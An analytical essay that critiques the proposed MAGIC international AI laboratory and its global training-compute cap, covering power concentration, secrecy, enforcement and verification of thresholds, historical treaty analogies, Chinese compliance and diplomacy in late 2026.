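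### Miotti's move towards a ban

By 2024, Miotti had moved closer to the people who objected to the exemption. Under *A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, countries would first act to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and finally work on the science needed for "transformative AI under human control". The plan includes a joint international project called GUARD, but only after the initial prohibitions.

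In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20 years a "forcing function", because planners with a fixed number have to check whether their measures would hold for that long. He also compared the study of intelligence to the study of heat before anyone had a good measure of temperature. Developers cannot predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do. This is a problem for MAGIC's staged plan, which needs each increase in capability to be small and controlled.

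He no longer thought compute limits were enough, and *A Narrow Path* would also prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. In November 2025 he published an article in TIME calling for a ban.

Miotti still blamed competition for companies' failure to put safety first, still saw a need for international institutions, and still wanted most AI development to continue. The main change was in what he thought a joint laboratory should eventually build. The 2023 proposal allowed MAGIC to move on to very powerful systems once it had evidence that they were safe, whereas in the interview he described the long-term aim as transformative AI "as a tool", not superintelligence. His draft treaty of 2023 had already banned superintelligence, with no exemption for its international agency. Hausenloy and Dennis did not write any of these later texts, so the texts are not evidence of their current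 views.

### Power over the member states

An exempt laboratory could be a problem even if its systems were safe. If it succeeded, it would control the world's most capable AI, and nobody else could lawfully build a rival. Finke points out that a global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory, which makes it unusual for governments to want one. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the halt could end, that country could also prolong the halt by staying out.

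Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* treats concentrated power as the main reason not to merge Western projects, since separate developers can check one another. A worldwide monopoly would remove even more of these checks, although more governments would share control of it. The threat could also come from the project's staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists "internal power grabs" as a danger alongside theft, and recommends that the project's board set firm limits on the authority of AI systems used in research.

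Scher and colleagues answer a similar charge against their own agreement, which would track chips and monitor researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people, probably at a private company, would control superintelligence. MAGIC's supporters could reasonably make the same argument. A body that answers to many governments is better than a handful of people, but that is not a reason to prefer MAGIC to a complete halt, under which nobody would have such a system.

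One remedy that builds on MAGIC would let member states stop the central body. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few monitored sites, where both it and individual states could halt dangerous work. They would normally use shared off-switches, but in extreme cases one state could intervene alone.

Giving member governments the power to shut the project down would offer them some protection without rival laboratories of their own, but they would have to decide how many of them must agree. If one government can shut the project down, it can threaten to do so to extract concessions from the others. If most must agree, a small group that has taken control of the project only needs to win over enough governments to block a shutdown. Members would also need to know when to act, but MAGIC would show its most advanced research to only a few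 scientists.

### One secret site

Hausenloy and colleagues write that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret," and claim that the US military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946. The end date is wrong. President Truman announced the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945, and within a week the US government had published a technical history of the project.

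Before then, most Americans did not know about the project, but the Soviet Union did. Klaus Fuchs was one of several spies. Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he joined Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, separately passed on information about the plutonium bomb. George Koval reported on production plants in Tennessee and Ohio. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

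The project also had trouble combining secrecy with good research. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted scientists to know only their own part of the work, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, held open discussions for the scientific staff because these helped them solve problems faster. The discussions also gave Fuchs and Hall a wider view of the bomb. MAGIC would face the same choice, because people trying to understand a whole model cannot easily work on isolated pieces of it.

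MAGIC's supporters can reply that companies already hold dangerous models and probably guard them less well than a military-grade site would. A single site would also give spies fewer targets, though that site would be a more valuable one. But the compute cap only limits training, so it would offer little protection if someone stole a model that MAGIC had already trained. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control the chips that run it as well as those used for training, which requires more intrusive inspections. After a theft from MAGIC, governments would therefore need to inspect ordinary data centres that had never trained anything above the cap.

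## Whether states could agree to the cap and enforce it

In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP as the moratorium threshold, "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models". A thousand H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach this limit in 29 days.

Frontier models had already far exceeded the proposed cap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out seven months before the MAGIC paper. The cap would therefore have pushed outside development below its 2023 level rather than freezing it there. OpenAI would have had to train its next model with about a twentieth of the compute it used for GPT-4.

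The gap has widened since. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. The number above the proposed cap was between those two counts, which fits MIRI's figure of 50 to 100. The largest training run Epoch lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap. Many of these figures are rough because companies publish little about their training runs. When Epoch infers compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of about two on average.

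Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one training run at 40 per cent of its rated speed, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in 28 minutes and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in ten days. Efficiency would be somewhat lower with so many chips working at once, but even a tenth of the site would break the cap in less than five hours.

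### A limit that has to keep falling

The cap's supporters want to limit capability by limiting compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to roughly a third each year. To hold other developers to the capability achievable with 10^24 FLOP in October 2023, governments would have had to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 a year later, 1.1 × 10^23 in October 2025 and 3.7 × 10^22 in October 2026.

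Other estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more, and reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any developer has used to reach a given test score, and estimates a factor of 60 a year.

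The table applies four of these rates to a cap that started at 10^24 in October 2023. Its last column shows how long a cluster of 16 H100s would need to reach the new limit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to that size outside monitored facilities.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap in October 2026 | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
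|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 67 days |
| 10 times | 10^21 FLOP | 43 hours |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 minutes |

The highest rate is probably too high for a world with a cap. It measures how little compute followers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, and they can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. Under the cap they would have less to copy, because MAGIC would keep its methods secret and nobody else would build larger models. But even at the threefold rate, half a million dollars' worth of chips could now break the cap in about ten weeks. Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, and together the two trends would have cut the cost of training a given capability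 about ninetyfold in three years. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), one consumer graphics chip could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then probably no longer control AI through compute.

Supporters of a cap could reply that governments can start from a limit higher than the October 2023 level, because developers have since released far more capable models without causing a catastrophe. At the threefold rate, every tenfold increase in the starting limit would give inspectors about two more years before the cap reached clusters too small to find. But a higher limit would also allow everyone outside MAGIC more capable systems, and nobody knows at what level these become dangerous.

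The limit would also have to change quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A yearly conference like the one in Miotti's draft treaty could respond many months late to a similar advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions a proposal by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of the treaty agency change thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. MAGIC would need a rule like this, but states might hesitate to let one official outlaw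 their companies' work with immediate effect.

### Compute spent after training

A training cap does not count the compute used to run a model. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it work for longer on each question, such as by writing out a long chain of reasoning or trying many solutions and keeping the best. Two companies with the same model, trained within the cap, could therefore have systems of very different ability if one owned far more chips. Scores for these "reasoning models" on Epoch's index of model capabilities have risen by 14 points a year since the first came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Some of that gain comes from extra training, but the cap would not cover the rest.

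Training compute has never been an exact guide to capability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI used more data in Grok 4's initial training than any earlier model had received, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The later drafts deal with some of this. The *Tentative Draft* would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, as well as new runs above 10^24. Miotti's draft had left open how to count operations of different precision, and the *Tentative Draft* uses 16-bit equivalents or the actual total, whichever is higher. But its limits do not cover methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement may rely too heavily on compute remaining the main route to capability.

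Drafters do not agree on the numbers either. Scher and colleagues would set their ban at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. The proposals covered in *International Agreements on AI Safety* have thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range, partly because they attach different rules to them. Miotti's draft, for example, would begin oversight at 10^21 but would not ban anything at that level. Existing law has been more lenient. The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers above 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required only reports, from 10^26. *International Agreements on AI Safety* itself proposes a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would choose the threshold, audit models above it and have governments pause any that posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

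### What cloud records can prove

The MAGIC paper's claim that cloud providers' existing records would be enough is only partly right. Providers know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the FLOP that customer could have used. Under a high cap, a regulator could use these records to rule out violations by nearly every customer. But renting a thousand H100s for 26 hours would be enough to reach a cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the records alone would not show whether the customer had trained a model or only used one.

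The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, supports part of the claim. The scientists consider it technically feasible for developers to notify a government or an international body before a large run, and for cloud providers to check the notice before granting access. One country's law could reach most of the world's AI compute, since Epoch reports that five American companies held about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. But the board also concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, and its scheme needs notices, checks and perhaps licences that do not exist today. The MAGIC paper was too optimistic about enforcement, even for friendly states.

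The board expects that rival states would want much more: chips able to detect tampering, joint audits to rule out secret "backdoors", and protection against anyone smuggling or altering chips on the way to a data centre. It thinks sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Experts disagree about whether these could ever work between states. The most optimistic expect production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

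In the meantime, inspectors could use simpler tools, such as sealed meters that record how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. A large training run makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions on its own. The meters could therefore help inspectors tell which is happening, but could not show what the chips were computing. The board also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. This arrangement would suit the MAGIC site better than the world's commercial data centres.

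*International Agreements on AI Safety* ranks customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and hardware mechanisms. Satellites can find a large data centre by its size and heat, but someone has to go inside to learn what it is being used for. The review gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because its members can demand an inspection if they suspect a violation, although no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

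A state or company that wanted to cheat could hide chips, split the work into smaller runs, disguise training as ordinary use, or rent capacity in a country with weak enforcement. A low cap makes all of these easier. The estimate behind Plan A is that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That is reassuring if a dangerous project needs a large share of the world's compute, but much less so if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, which 1.5 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone could reach in 31 hours.

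Inspectors also have little time to respond to open cheating. The MAGIC proposal would not stop companies from keeping huge data centres to run their existing models. A government that left the treaty could use one of these centres for training, and might complete a run the size of Grok 4's in ten days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place makes this "breakout time" short, but they accept the risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They rely on strong verification and on governments being willing to act fast.

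### Montreal and Baruch

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the MAGIC paper's example of states phasing out a dangerous technology. Several things made the phase-out easier besides the substitutes that industry could sell. A handful of chemical companies made most of the ozone-destroying gases, the gases had little military value, and scientists had measured the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer members ten more years to comply, and later paid for much of their conversion.

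The AI industry is concentrated, as the industry regulated by the Montreal Protocol was. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Trade restrictions could also work in a similar way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research which found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and could be enforced. MAGIC's plan to share benefits could play the same role as the protocol's payments to poorer countries. But a more capable general-purpose model has no substitute, except for people who would be content with narrow tools. Scientists also disagree about how likely the feared catastrophe is, and no instrument can measure it in advance the way instruments measured ozone.

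The Baruch Plan is the closer comparison because it also concerned a technology with great military value. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946 and offered to give them up once the proposed authority was in full control. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also objected to inspectors on its territory and to a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. By then it had its own bomb programme and stolen American designs, so it had good reason to expect to catch up.

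Most of these obstacles would return with MAGIC. Each major power would have to stop before it could be sure that the other had, and to admit foreigners to its most sensitive sites. The proposal leaves open whether it could veto MAGIC's decisions. One difference is that the leader would now give up more than its rival under a cap. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is a huge disadvantage in an open race, but the data centre could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A universal cap of that size would remove much of America's advantage in training, though its companies would still have more chips for running their models.

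Starting with national bans, as the MAGIC paper proposes, would not gain the United States much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause would give the United States and China perhaps a couple of years before others caught up.

### Keeping China in the agreement

Even if China signed the agreement, it might not enforce the rules consistently at home. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, like many Western plans, relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians and can shut down a company's project. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party, and their enforcement tends to follow the Party's current priorities. If leaders decided that a company was important to the country, officials might overlook training runs that exceeded the cap, slightly at first and then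 by more.

Growth and investment help local officials' careers, which gives them a reason to shield companies from regulation. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI company that brings jobs and prestige to a province could expect similar protection. Other countries have this problem too. American states compete for data centres, and Washington may be just as reluctant to punish the country's leading AI companies.

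China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model. Its regulators are not independent either, but they are technically competent and work with IAEA inspectors. A treaty could require competence and outside access instead of independence. Beijing could also send inspectors from the central government, as it did over pollution, and the treaty could offer local authorities equipment and training so that foreign specialists had a reason to be there.

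None of that helps if the national government decides to leave. China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, because it could lose access to them if it broke the treaty. That threat weakens as China's own chips improve, and leaving becomes more attractive if China thinks the United States is about to leave too. China might stay longer if members received something they could not get alone, such as influence over MAGIC's research or use of its best models. But the most valuable of these benefits would come only after MAGIC had succeeded, and members would have to obey the cap from the start.

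Supporters' best reply is that leaders may come to fear the race more than they fear restraint. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. The Cold War gives this some support, because fear of nuclear war eventually made both sides more flexible. The Soviet Union, which had refused inspections in 1946, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and accepted American inspectors at its missile sites in 1987. But this took four decades, and both superpowers kept their own weapons throughout, so the history is better evidence that states can agree to mutual limits than that they would hand the technology to one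 international body.

### Governments in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI directly when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

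In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could be the start of a verification system, but the announced list doesn't include a limit on training.

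The strictest new measure is an American rule aimed at China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Like MAGIC's cap, the rule works through the owners of data centres, and it shows that a government is willing to control who uses large amounts of compute abroad. But it lets American companies train models of any size. It also gives China another reason to make its own chips. Over time, that would weaken the threat of cutting off China's chip supply, which a treaty might need to keep China in.

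No government is known to have backed a single international developer. A government can support human control of AI without supporting MAGIC, because it can require human control of any number of competing systems. Even a government that wanted slower development could seek the same limit on every company and keep its own companies. To join MAGIC, it would have to close its most advanced projects and rely on a laboratory that it could not run alone. Neither the Shenzhen talks nor the British proposal calls for any country to do that.
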